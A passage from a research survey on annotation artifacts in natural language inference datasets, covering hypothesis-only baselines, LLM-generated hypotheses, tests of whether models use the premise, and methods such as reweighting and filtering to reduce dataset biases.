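| Llama 2 | 58 | 91 | 70 | 81 |
| Mistral | 51 | 77 | 86 | 72 |
| GPT-4 | 65 | 73 | 68 | 96 |

The label could be predicted from the hypothesis alone more often when a model wrote it than when a worker did. A classifier trained on SNLI was also more accurate on GPT-4's hypotheses than on new ones from SNLI, but a classifier trained on GPT-4's hypotheses labeled only 65% of SNLI's correctly. GPT-4 apparently relied heavily on some of the workers' cues but rarely used many others.

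The models were also very repetitive. More than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of the total, contain the phrase "swimming in a pool". A Naive Bayes classifier limited to ten words scored above 60% on each of the three models' data, but on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label. The design encouraged this repetition, because the models answered each caption separately and so couldn't follow SNLI's advice not to reuse a sentence for many captions.

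One possible reason the models and the workers share cues is that the task pushes any competent writer towards the same solutions. A safe way to write a true caption is to be vague, and a safe way to write a false one is to describe an activity that rules out the one in the picture. In GPT-4's data, "sleeping" appears in contradictions 91% of the time and "cat" 90% of the time, although neither word is in the prompt.

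The models may also have copied the sample answer, which appears twice in the prompt, once in the instructions and once to show the required format. Language models often reuse material from their prompts. "There", the first word of the sample entailment, occurs 16,707 times in Mistral's data, and 99% of the hypotheses with it are entailments. In the same data, 91% of hypotheses with "couch" are contradictions. Copying explains these words well, but it can't explain "cat".

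Finally, the models may have learned the patterns from SNLI, which was published in 2015 and could easily be in their training data. Proebsting and Poliak compared each model's hypotheses with the workers' for the same captions and labels. On average, the two hypotheses shared only about a fifth of their distinct words, and a manual review of thousands of examples suggested that the models were not paraphrasing SNLI. This makes large-scale copying unlikely, but a model could have learned from SNLI which words go with "definitely false" without memorising any sentences. Proebsting and Poliak also tried three models whose public training data could be checked for SNLI, but those models couldn't write accurate entailments.

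The demands of the task seem to best explain the general strategies, and copying seems to best explain words such as "There". But prior exposure to SNLI could have contributed to both. The results still show that a dataset can have strong artifacts without hurried or badly paid writers. They don't show that the same patterns occur in ordinary language, because the models were also told to write one true, one possible and one false caption. The models also learned to write from human text, so they aren't independent of human habits.

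### Sentences that nobody wrote to order

Feder and colleagues claim that negation goes with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text "produced under more natural conditions", citing the 2018 studies by Gururangan and colleagues and by Poliak and colleagues. Gururangan and colleagues clearly establish the link in crowdsourced data, but they don't measure it in natural text. Negation is also a cue for contradiction in SICK, which shows that the link can arise without workers writing to a label, though SICK isn't natural text either.

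Poliak and colleagues examined more kinds of data, including five datasets in which people only judged pairs that had been assembled in another way. On three of these, a classifier given only the hypothesis did no better than always guessing the most common label. One of the three, Multiple Premise Entailment (MPE), is particularly relevant because it draws on Flickr30k, the source of SNLI's premises. Its hypotheses are simplified versions of captions that people had written for the photographs. The classifier's accuracy on MPE was 42.4%, exactly the share of the most common label. However, MPE has only about 10,000 examples, which may be too few for a classifier to learn from.

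The classifier did better on SciTail, which pairs sentences from science texts with statements made from exam questions and answers. It scored 66.6% on the test set, compared with 60.0% for always guessing the most common label. Poliak and colleagues saw no general trend linked to how the datasets were built. Their scores also combine every cue in the hypotheses, so we can't tell from them whether negation in particular predicts contradiction. The two studies therefore support Feder and colleagues' claim about crowdsourced data but not their claim about natural text.

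*Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (Vania, Chen and Bowman, 2020) makes a more direct comparison. For two datasets, workers wrote hypotheses in the usual way, using premises from news articles and Wikipedia. For two more, a program searched the same sources for pairs of similar sentences, and workers only labelled them. A fifth dataset paired English Wikipedia sentences with machine translations of similar sentences from other languages. The two written datasets had about 3,000 examples each. Labelling was cheaper, so the same money paid for more than 6,000 examples in each of the other three.

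The scores of classifiers trained and tested on the same dataset are not very informative. On the written Wikipedia hypotheses, for example, the classifier scored 32.1%, exactly the share of contradictions in the test set, which suggests that it labeled every example a contradiction. Vania and colleagues also tested each classifier on the other datasets, and those results are more informative. The table shows two classifiers that were given only hypotheses, one trained on about 3,000 MultiNLI examples and the other on the written news hypotheses.

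| Test hypotheses | Commonest label (%) | Trained on MultiNLI (%) | Trained on written news (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written, news | 38.1 | 46.5 | 47.8 |
| Written, Wikipedia | 35.5 | 50.4 | 46.6 |
| Found by search, news | 44.3 | 33.3 | 33.8 |
| Found by search, Wikipedia | 45.0 | 38.4 | 33.6 |
| Translated, Wikipedia | 40.5 | 36.2 | 37.4 |

Both classifiers did better on written hypotheses than always guessing the most common label would, including on hypotheses from a source they hadn't trained on. On found and translated sentences, both fell below that baseline and were close to random guessing. This suggests that the cues people leave when they write a sentence to fit a label are largely missing from sentences that already existed, even when the subject matter is similar. Each test set has only 219 to 234 pairs, so a score could be off by about six points in either direction. The found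 news sentences are also about twice as long as the written ones, which could have lowered the classifiers' scores.

The word lists show the same contrast. In both written datasets, the three words most strongly associated with contradiction are "never", "any" and, depending on the dataset, "no" or "not". No negative word is among the top three in the found or translated datasets. For found Wikipedia sentences, the top words are "census", "population" and "2010", perhaps because two sentences that give different population figures appear to contradict each other.

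This is better support for Feder and colleagues' claim than the studies they cite, but it doesn't show that the link is absent. A list of three words would leave out a weaker association, and Vania and colleagues don't report how many of the found sentences that contain a negation are contradictions.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the natural-property view, which holds that negation is linked to contradiction because people use it to deny things. A Wikipedia sentence with "never" may deny a common misconception, but it wasn't written in response to the sentence paired with it, as an SNLI hypothesis is, so there is little reason to expect it to contradict that sentence. We would therefore expect a weak link in found pairs under both the instruction account and the natural-property view.

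### Patterns that come from pairing

Found sentences have artifacts of their own. Vania and colleagues' program selected sentences with similar words, and the overlap between the two sentences became a strong clue to the label. In the found news pairs used for training, the premise and hypothesis shared 47% of their distinct words in entailments but 22% in contradictions. In the written news pairs, the figures were 24% and 18%. A classifier given only the hypothesis can't detect overlap, so a low score from it doesn't mean that a dataset is free of artifacts.

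Fact checking has a similar problem. A fact-checking system decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. The label for insufficient evidence, "not enough information", corresponds roughly to neutral in NLI. To create examples with this label, dataset builders have to choose evidence that doesn't settle the claim. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) studies the effects of that choice on SciFact, a dataset of expert-written scientific claims.

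They kept the claims comparable and varied only the insufficient evidence. In one version it was a fixed placeholder that stood for missing evidence, in another an unrelated passage. In harder versions it was a passage about the same subject that didn't settle the claim. A language model trained on placeholders identified other placeholders perfectly but recognised none of the harder cases. Qiu and colleagues confirmed the result on 54 examples that people had checked by hand:

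| Insufficient evidence used in training | Hard cases recognised (%) |
|---|---|
| Placeholder | 0 |
| Unrelated passage | 22 |
| Passage with many of the claim's words | 69 |
| Passage from a cited document that doesn't settle the claim | 68 |

The model trained on unrelated passages most often mistook the hard cases for support. Qwen2.5-7B, a larger chat model of a newer type, failed in the same way after training on placeholders alone, though it had handled the hard cases well without any training on the task.

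Nobody wrote the evidence in this dataset to fit a label, and the regularity in the placeholder version comes entirely from a decision by the dataset's builders, not from how people use language. Using existing text instead of text written by workers therefore removes one source of artifacts but can introduce another, so comparisons between written and found data have to control for how the pairs were constructed.

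### A comparison that would separate the causes

To find out how much of the link between negation and contradiction comes from asking workers for a false sentence, researchers would need to pair the same premises with second sentences from four sources. A search program would supply some, and others would be genuine responses, such as replies in a discussion or newspaper corrections. Workers would write the rest, with one group asked only for a sentence related to the premise and another given SNLI's instructions. Other people would then label all the pairs without knowing their origin.

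For each kind of second sentence, the study would compare the share of contradictions among sentences with a negation to the share among all sentences. If the link between negation and contradiction were about as strong in genuine responses and in sentences written without a target label as in SNLI-style data, this would be good evidence that it comes from how people use negation. If it were strong only when workers had to write a false sentence, the instructions would be the main cause. An intermediate result would give a rough estimate of how much each contributes.

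None of these studies includes all four groups. Vania and colleagues have the sentences found by a search program and those written to fit a label, but not the two groups in between, which matter most for the natural-property view. They released their data, so anyone could at least count how often negative sentences are contradictions in the pairs the program found.

About 100 negative sentences would be enough to distinguish a contradiction share of 50% from one of 33%. Negation is so rare in Flickr30k that finding that many would take about 18,000 captions. News and conversation would probably be more practical sources.

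The role of the sample answer is easier to test, because two groups of workers could receive the same captions and instructions but different sample answers. Bowman and colleagues and Parrish and colleagues changed more than the sample answer, so their results can't isolate its effect. The experiment would be cheap to run with language models, but Proebsting and Poliak used only one prompt and left variations to later work. If the sample answer no longer mentioned a couch, and "couch" stopped predicting contradiction while "sleeping" still did, copying from the sample answer would explain only "couch". Testing whether "sleeping" came from SNLI would also require a capable model whose training data didn't include the dataset.

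## Whether models that see the premise still rely on the regularities

Wherever the cues in SNLI come from, they inflate a model's score only if the model uses them. A hypothesis-only baseline can't show whether a model that sees the premise uses these cues, because the baseline is a separate model that never sees the premise. ELECTRA-Small scored 89.4% on SNLI with the premise, but it may have used word cues for most examples and the premise for the rest, or the premise throughout. Román Jaimes infers that accuracy between 33.3% and the 61.6% it scored without the premise probably comes from spurious correlations. But a model that reads both sentences and often misjudges them could also score in that range.

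In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) describe a thought experiment in which people learn a task from examples that contain artifacts. People who see only part of each example can learn only the artifacts, but those who see whole examples may learn the task properly, even though the artifacts are still there.

### Editing the premise

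To find out which of these happens in practice, Srikanth and Rudinger trained the language model RoBERTa-base on SNLI. It scored 70% from the hypothesis alone and 91% with the premise. They then picked test examples that either the hypothesis-only model or a bag-of-words classifier had labelled correctly, since these were likely to contain a cue. They rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed, and left the hypothesis unchanged.

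For example, one premise describes a little girl walking an ox in a lush green field, and the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts it. In the edited premise, the girl sits on an ox as it carries her through the Sahara, so the premise now entails the same hypothesis. A model given only the hypothesis must give the same answer both times.

They made 50 such edits for each of the six possible changes of label. One author wrote the edits and the other labelled the results without seeing the intended label. Their agreement was substantial, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

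Another 300 examples came from δ-NLI, a dataset in which a third sentence, the update, makes a neutral hypothesis more or less likely. For example, given the premise that a man is sitting in a dim restaurant, the update "He is browsing a menu" weakens the hypothesis that he is eating. RoBERTa scored 65% with the update alone and 82% with all three sentences. For these examples, Srikanth and Rudinger edited the hypothesis and kept the premise and the update. The table gives the accuracy of the models given all three sentences.

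| Dataset | Original label | Label after the edit | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Entailment | Neutral | 76 |
| SNLI | Entailment | Contradiction | 76 |
| SNLI | Neutral | Entailment | 42 |
| SNLI | Neutral | Contradiction | 78 |
| SNLI | Contradiction | Entailment | 90 |
| SNLI | Contradiction | Neutral | 78 |
| δ-NLI | Weakener | Strengthener | 76 |
| δ-NLI | Strengthener | Weakener | 75 |

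Bag-of-words classifiers, run as a control on the full edited examples, scored 16% on SNLI and 24.3% on δ-NLI, well below the 33% and 50% expected from guessing. So the edits had not introduced new word cues that revealed the answer, and a model that mostly follows the old cues does very badly on these examples. RoBERTa averaged 73% on the SNLI edits, which it could not have done without using the premise.

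Srikanth and Rudinger summarise the model as "consistently achieving above 70% accuracy", but its accuracy was only 42% on neutral examples turned into entailments. With only 50 examples, the true figure could be from about 28% to 56%, so the model may have been doing no better than guessing. It could generally recognise entailment, since its accuracy was 90% on contradictions turned into entailments. Neutral hypotheses in SNLI often contain an added reason or detail, and RoBERTa may have learned to treat such additions as a sign of neutral even when the premise confirms them. These examples may also just require harder inferences, and the accuracy figures aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

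Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) later did the reverse in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* They kept the context and had people reword the sentence that carries the cues, without changing the answer. They then measured how often a model got two wordings of the same problem both right or both wrong. If a model got 80% of the wordings of every problem right, this figure would be 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. If it got every wording right for 80% of the problems and every wording wrong for the rest, the figure would be 1. No model they tested was fully consistent. We would expect this if models rely on particular words, but rewording can also change a model's answer for reasons unrelated to annotation artifacts.

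### Replacing the premise with an unrelated one

Editing by hand is slow, and Srikanth and Rudinger tested only one type of model. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated the test and applied it to ten datasets. For NLI, they took the examples that a model had labelled entailment or contradiction and replaced each premise with one drawn at random from another example. The correct label for the new pair is nearly always neutral, so a model that uses the premise should change its answer. Their attentiveness score is the share of answers that change, averaged over five random premises per example.

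They ran the same test on other tasks with two-part inputs. The table compares the attentiveness of models trained on six of the datasets with the best score of any model trained on only part of the input.

| Dataset | Task | Best partial-input score (%) | Commonest label (%) | Attentiveness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | NLI | 61.7 | 35.4 | 46.9–81.8 |
| RTE | NLI | 63.2 | 52.7 | 97.0–100 |
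| WANLI | NLI | 55.7 | 48.3 | 97.8–99.8 |
| QQP | Paraphrase detection | 78.8 | 63.2 | 97.1–99.9 |
| PAWS | Paraphrase detection | 58.6 | 55.8 | 78.7–100 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Reading comprehension | 98.5 | 33.4 | 97.6–99.5 |

The partial-input score is a poor predictor of how full-input models behave. On SQuAD 2.0, a model could find the answer almost every time from the question and an unrelated passage with the answer inserted. Yet models trained on the real passages nearly always changed their answer when given the wrong passage. Models kept their answer despite a wrong premise most often on MultiNLI. The lowest attentiveness there (the share of answers that changed) was 46.9%, from a model that had barely learned the task and scored only 60.9% on ordinary examples. But BERT-large, which scored 86.3% on ordinary examples, changed its answer only 64.3% of the time.

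Elazar and colleagues also tested models using only prompts, with or without a few worked examples. Without examples, GPT-3 had an accuracy of 53.7% on MultiNLI and an attentiveness of 92.9%. With nine, its accuracy rose to 77.4% while its attentiveness fell to 62.0%. They suspect that GPT-3 may have memorised MultiNLI's labels. It might also have learned the cues from the examples, or answered "neutral" less often. A model can score high on both measures. Flan-T5-XL, a smaller model trained on many tasks, had an accuracy of 89.5% and an attentiveness of 98.9%.

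An unrelated premise is also an unusual input for a model trained on MultiNLI, because the workers always wrote hypotheses about the premise they were given. The model may rely on the hypothesis just because it never learned how to handle an irrelevant premise. When Elazar and colleagues added randomly paired examples, labelled neutral, to the training data, the attentiveness of T5-large rose from 71.5% to 99.7% and its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. But the model may have learned only that sentences with nothing in common are neutral. Elazar and colleagues warn that a model relying on word overlap could get a near-perfect attentiveness score, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

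They left out SNLI because the method doesn't suit it. Only 70% of 50 randomly paired SNLI examples were neutral. Both sentences often mention "a man" or "a person", and under SNLI's convention that both describe the same scene, they can contradict each other.

Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Learn, Ground*, avoided this problem by replacing every SNLI premise with "Something is happening". That premise gives almost no evidence for or against any hypothesis, so a model that always answered neutral would match about a third of the original labels. A RoBERTa model trained for NLI matched 51.4% on the Easy examples and 28.1% on the Hard ones, so it was guessing from the hypothesis. With the real premises, the same model scored 98.9% on Easy examples and 83.1% on Hard ones. It could therefore guess from the hypothesis when the premise was uninformative and still use the premise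 when it was informative. This would also reconcile the editing experiment with the results on MultiNLI.

Ignatev and colleagues tested GPT-4o without training it on SNLI. It scored 96.3% on the Easy examples and 85.6% on the Hard ones, a gap of about 11 points, compared with 16 for RoBERTa. GPT-4o's gap could mean that it learned SNLI's cues from its general training data, or only that the Hard examples are harder for other reasons.

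### When the baseline fails

A partial-input baseline's poor performance on a dataset also doesn't prove that the dataset is clean. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrated this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by building two broken versions of SNLI. For the first, they copied every example three times, once with each label, and replaced the premise with the name of the label. A hypothesis-only model can't beat chance on this version because every hypothesis appears equally often with each label, but a model that also gets the premise can read the answer from it.

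Because a premise-only model would expose the trick in the first version, the second version added one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis, so that only the two words together gave the label.

| Code word in the premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
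| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word occurs once with each label, so no code word predicts the label on its own. If the examples contained only the code words, they would meet Gardner and colleagues' definition of a competency problem. But a model could label every example correctly by memorising nine combinations, which requires no understanding of English.

To look for such combinations in the real SNLI, Feng and colleagues gave a BERT model the hypothesis and only the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1% with the hypothesis alone to 74.6%, which removed about 15% of the errors. In one example, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying", the noun is "camera", and the correct label is contradiction. People in photo captions tend to smile at cameras, and the most similar training examples also paired a camera with a crying child.

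Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because a person wouldn't see a contradiction between "camera" and a crying boy. But the noun also describes the scene, so some of the gain may come from sensible inferences. The 15% is therefore better read as an upper limit on what this trick achieves.

The same limit applies to newer datasets. The low hypothesis-only scores on *SEA-NLI*, for example, don't rule out a cue that combines words from both sentences.

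### Answering from what the model already believes

A language model that has never trained on an NLI dataset can still ignore the premise, because it may already treat the hypothesis as true or false. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, studied this in LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B, with four worked examples in the prompt. They first asked each model whether a hypothesis was true, false or unknown. Then they kept the names in the premise but changed the relation between them. For example, if "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" becomes "George Bush resided in Texas", the premise no longer entails that Bush is a politician from Texas.

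With these random premises, the models were 1.9 to 2.2 times as likely to answer "entailment" if they had labeled the hypothesis true. McKenna and colleagues call this attestation bias. They also divided the original examples by whether the correct answer agreed with the model's label for the hypothesis. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 when the two agreed and 10.8 when they didn't. PaLM fell from 79.1 to 31.5.

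A model with attestation bias relies on the hypothesis, but not on an annotation artifact. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) points out that this bias comes from general pre-training, whereas the hypothesis-only baseline exploits patterns in a labelled dataset. Balancing "nobody" across SNLI's labels would therefore not stop a model from relying on what it learned in pre-training, such as that Bush is a politician.

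McKenna and colleagues found a second bias that comes from general text. The models were more likely to answer entailment if the hypothesis used a more common verb phrase than the premise. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (Cheng, Wang and Steedman, 2025) found the same pattern in the labels of four NLI datasets, including MultiNLI. Its explanation is that specific statements entail general ones, and general words tend to be more common. For example, someone who whispers to a friend also talks to the friend, and "talk" is more common than "whisper".

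In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, newer models also did worse on examples that went against the frequency pattern. Llama-3-8B scored 61.7 on these and 74.0 on examples that followed the pattern. After fine-tuning on inference data, the scores were 62.5 and 85.2. Cheng and colleagues conclude that training increased the model's reliance on frequency. However, the gap grew because the model improved on examples that followed the pattern, while its score on the others hardly changed. Here the regularity reflects something true about meaning, and relying on it lowers accuracy only on the exceptions.

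### Recent models

More recent tests of whether models confuse "this follows" with "this is true" mostly use syllogisms. From "All canines are cats" and "All canines are dogs" it follows that some dogs are cats, so the argument is valid even though its conclusion is false. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured the content effect, which is the average of two drops in accuracy. One is the drop on valid arguments when the conclusion is false, and the other is the drop on invalid arguments when the conclusion is true. For Qwen2.5-32B, answering directly,

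CE = ½ [(100 − 60.9) + (98.0 − 67.5)] ≈ 34.8 points

When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the effect fell to 9.6 points, and for Qwen3-14B it fell from 21.3 points to 1.4. Bertolazzi and colleagues also found that the models represent validity and plausibility in similar ways internally. Adding the internal pattern for "plausible" could make a model call an invalid argument valid.

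*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) also reports the bias in most of the models tested, and *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports a large content effect in Qwen 3 4B, a small model. But syllogisms are judged by strict validity, while NLI is judged by what a typical reader would infer, which may involve background knowledge. Some of what counts as bias in a syllogism would therefore be acceptable in NLI.

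*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tests how well models perform on NLI datasets when the nouns are missing. Systems that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance on MultiNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, the dataset of examples written to fool a model. The hypothesis reveals less about the label in ANLI. According to *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025), a large T5 model trained on hypotheses alone scored 64.2% on MultiNLI and 52.6% on ANLI.

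*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* tested whether memorisation could also explain why models do well on damaged MultiNLI examples. It found no link between signs that a model had seen the data and its robustness. On 368 new examples that no model could have seen, all eight language models kept more of their performance when the examples were written in MultiNLI's style than when they lacked its cues. This advantage disappeared when the function words (such as "not" and "there") were removed too.

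This is the most direct evidence that recent language models can use MultiNLI's cues, but a sentence without nouns gives a model little other information to use. The evidence is also mixed. Examples solvable from the hypothesis alone were more robust overall, but the hosted models showed no such effect on MultiNLI. It is still unclear whether reasoning models show the same pattern.

Research on the inner workings of models suggests that a model can use the context and follow a shortcut in the same answer. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on completing sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models preferred the correct answer to the incorrect one only 45% to 58% of the time, compared with 92% to 97% for the versions without a negation. Yet adding the negation shifted the model's preference towards the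 correct answer in 95% to 98% of cases, though often not far enough for the model to prefer it.

Zhou and colleagues traced many of the errors to attention in the later layers, which promotes words that often occur with "amphibian", such as "frog". Disabling attention in those layers raised Llama-3.1's accuracy on negated sentences from 50.5% to 67.8%. The models had processed "not" correctly, but the later layers partly overrode the result. The task was sentence completion, not NLI, and the fault differs from the one in SNLI, where the concern is that a model gives "not" too much weight. But the finding means that a wrong answer doesn't prove that a model ignored the word that should have changed it.

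### What this means for removal and for natural defaults

A strong hypothesis-only baseline gives supporters of removal a reason to test a model, but it doesn't measure how much of the model's score to discount. The swapped premises are better evidence for their view, at least for MultiNLI, because competent models gave answers that the premise didn't support. But cleaning an NLI dataset until the hypothesis alone is useless would still leave cues that combine both sentences, and it wouldn't remove the beliefs a model brings from pre-training.

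Under the natural-property view, a model should abandon a default answer when the context gives evidence against it. RoBERTa mostly did so when Srikanth and Rudinger edited the premise. GPT-3.5 often kept its prior judgment of the hypothesis despite such evidence, which is an error.

Even under the natural-property view, a model should answer neutral rather than guess from the hypothesis when the premise doesn't settle the question. Schwartz and Stanovsky wanted their sentiment classifier to abstain when a review could be read either way, and answering neutral is the NLI equivalent. A model that answers contradiction because a hypothesis unrelated to the premise contains "nobody" is therefore wrong by their standard too.

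## Whether removing the regularities makes systems generalise better

Models trained without the regularities in SNLI and MultiNLI should do better on new data if those regularities are defects, and worse if they carry real information about language. Researchers have tested this by reweighting, deleting and editing training examples, and the results partly fit both predictions. The results depend heavily on where the new data come from, because a cue that two datasets share will help a model on both.

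### Giving more weight to counterexamples

In *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) kept every training example but changed how much each one counted. They used BERT to estimate p(y | h), the probability of an example's label y given only its hypothesis h, and gave the example a weight of 1/p(y | h). For any hypothesis, each label then has a total weight of p × 1/p = 1, so the hypothesis no longer predicts the label.

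For example, 88% of SNLI hypotheses with "sleeping" are contradictions. If the other two labels had 6% each, an entailed example would count about 15 times as much as a contradiction (0.88/0.06). A small error in a low probability changes such a weight a great deal, so Zhang and colleagues added a smoothing constant ε:

w = 1 / [(1 − ε) p(y | h) + ε]

With ε = 0.1, the entailed example counts about six times as much. They trained DIIN, one of the models Gururangan and colleagues had tested, with and without these weights. The table gives its accuracy for ε = 0.1. In JOCI, a program paired the sentences and people judged how likely the hypothesis was.

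| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary training (%) | Reweighted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | SNLI | 87.0 | 83.6 |
| SNLI | MultiNLI matched | 62.0 | 57.8 |
| SNLI | SICK | 52.1 | 53.5 |
| SNLI | JOCI | 45.6 | 47.8 |
| MultiNLI | MultiNLI matched | 76.2 | 71.5 |
| MultiNLI | SNLI | 68.5 | 64.2 |
| MultiNLI | SICK | 56.7 | 58.4 |
| MultiNLI | JOCI | 41.2 | 48.8 |

Reweighting lowered scores by three to five points on the two datasets whose workers wrote hypotheses to fit a label, even when the model was trained on one and tested on the other. It raised scores on JOCI and SICK, which were made differently. The largest gain was on JOCI after training on MultiNLI, whose cues tend to point to the wrong label there. The cues are mildly helpful on SICK, so the gain there must have another source, and Zhang and colleagues think the model had learned more about meaning. But a smaller ε, which made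 the hypothesis alone almost useless for predicting the label, lowered scores on the model's own test set by eight to ten points and left a gain of less than one point on SICK. They concluded that the patterns might be something to remove or "some kind of nature".

Reweighting also needs counterexamples. The phrase "Nobody is" occurs only in contradictions in SNLI's training data, so no choice of weights can balance it across the labels.

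### Training against a biased model

In product-of-experts training, a hypothesis-only model takes part in training the main model. For each example, the two models' probabilities are multiplied and rescaled to add up to 1:

p(y) ∝ p_main(y | premise, hypothesis) × p_biased(y | hypothesis)

Training then adjusts only the main model to improve this combined prediction, and at test time the main model works alone. Suppose the biased model gives contradiction a probability of 0.9 and the main model gives all three labels equal probability. The combined probability of contradiction is then also 0.9. If contradiction is the correct label, training corrects the main model only slightly. If the correct label is entailment, its combined probability is only 0.05, and the correction is more than nine times as large.

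*A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov, 2021) lists earlier results on HANS, a three-part challenge set in which every hypothesis uses only words from its premise. Product-of-experts training raised accuracy from 55.5% to 65.3% on one part and from 66.3% to 69.6% on another, but lowered it from 80.7% to 72.9% on the third. The average gain was less than two points.

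Their own method goes further and removes the hypothesis-only bias completely. They trained BART, a language model that generates text, to write a premise given a hypothesis and a label. To classify a pair, they calculate how probable its premise is under each label and choose the label with the highest value. By Bayes' rule,

p(y | P, H) ∝ p(P | y, H) × p(y | H)

where P is the premise and H the hypothesis. They set p(y | H) to one third for every label, so the hypothesis alone can't favour any of them.

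| BART model | SNLI (%) | SNLI Hard (%) | MultiNLI (%) | MultiNLI Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 90.8 | 81.0 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Premise generator | 70.8 | 73.2 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| Premise generator, then trained to classify | 86.3 | 82.2 | 79.7 | 76.5 |

The premise generator did about equally well on the full and Hard test sets, as an unbiased model should, but it did worse than the ordinary classifier on both. This doesn't show that the cues were needed, because writing a whole premise is harder than choosing a label, and Asael and colleagues found that people who explained SNLI labels highlighted less than 21% of the premise's words on average. Training the generator further as a classifier brought some bias back. The resulting model beat the ordinary classifier by about one point on SNLI's Hard examples, but trailed it by more than two points on MultiNLI's Hard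 examples and by more than four on each full test set.

In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, Mathew (April 2026) reported that this training barely lowered the SNLI accuracy of ELECTRA-Small, a model with 14 million parameters, from 89.3% to 89.1%. On 150 test examples with negation and high word overlap, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, a difference of about six examples.

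The method reweights examples rather than combining predictions, despite its name. It gives an example less weight when the hypothesis-only model is confident, whether or not that model is right. An entailed example with "nobody" would therefore lose weight too, although Zhang and colleagues' method promotes such counterexamples.

Mathew also measured how often the full model gave the same answer as the hypothesis-only model, and this fell from 49.9% to 45.0%. Less agreement isn't always better, because a perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model whenever the latter was right. The paper gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another. If 45.8% is correct, training brought the model closer to the ideal level of agreement, but if 57.7% is correct, it moved the model further away. The graph comparing different strengths of reweighting shows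 simulated results, so it can't show which happened.

### Leaving out the easy examples

Adversarial filtering removes easy examples from the training data. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) studied a version called AFLite. They trained RoBERTa-large on a random tenth of SNLI, set that tenth aside, and used the model to convert the other examples into numerical representations. AFLite repeatedly splits these examples at random, trains a linear classifier on one part and uses it to label the rest. It then removes the examples that the classifiers labelled correctly most often and repeats the process on those that remain.

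The researchers stopped removing examples when about 182,000 of SNLI's 550,000 were left, and compared three RoBERTa-large models. The HANS figures cover only pairs in which the premise does not entail the hypothesis. The other tests are handwritten diagnostic examples and automatically generated "stress tests".

| Test | All of SNLI (%) | Random third (%) | Filtered third (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
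| HANS, premise's words rearranged | 88.4 | 56.6 | 94.1 |
| HANS, unbroken string from the premise | 28.2 | 19.6 | 46.3 |
| HANS, complete phrase or clause from the premise | 21.7 | 13.8 | 38.5 |
| Diagnostics, world knowledge | 51.8 | 56.4 | 53.9 |
| Stress tests, reasoning | 77.9 | 68.4 | 79.1 |
| Stress tests, spelling errors | 79.8 | 78.6 | 79.5 |

A model trained on the filtered third scored 6 to 18 points higher on HANS than one trained on the full dataset, but there was little difference on most of the other tests. On diagnostic examples about who did what to whom, accuracy fell from 72.6% to 69.9%. The HANS gains may also overstate the benefit, because a model can improve on pairs without entailment just by answering "entailment" less often, and Le Bras and colleagues note that the filtered data contain many more neutral examples than contradictions.

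Dataset cartography selects examples by how a model's predictions change during training. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa-large on a whole dataset and recorded the probability it gave each example's correct label after every pass through the data. An example's confidence is the mean of these probabilities, and its variability is their standard deviation. An example with probabilities of 0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.3 has a confidence of 0.54 and a variability of 0.30.

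Most examples have high confidence and low variability and are called "easy to learn". Examples with low confidence and low variability are "hard to learn", and those with high variability are "ambiguous". The next table compares models trained on different thirds of the data.

| Training data | SNLI test (%) | Diagnostics after SNLI (%) | MultiNLI matched (%) | Diagnostics after MultiNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
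| All | 92.0 | 61.8 | 90.2 | 65.0 |
| Random third | 91.3 | 60.4 | 89.8 | 64.6 |
| Hard-to-learn third | 91.8 | 62.0 | 89.5 | 65.3 |
| Ambiguous third | 92.2 | 63.5 | 90.1 | 66.9 |

Training on the ambiguous third barely lowered scores on the original test sets and raised scores on the diagnostics by nearly two points. These scores are the best of three runs, so differences this small need some caution.

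Gardner and colleagues balanced the labels in SNLI's ambiguous examples and applied their significance test, which flagged far fewer words than in a random sample of the same size. Weak associations decreased as well as strong ones. This supports their view that single-word correlations hinder generalisation. But ambiguous examples are also harder and more informative in other ways, so the gain in generalisation from training on them can't be credited to the reduced correlations alone.

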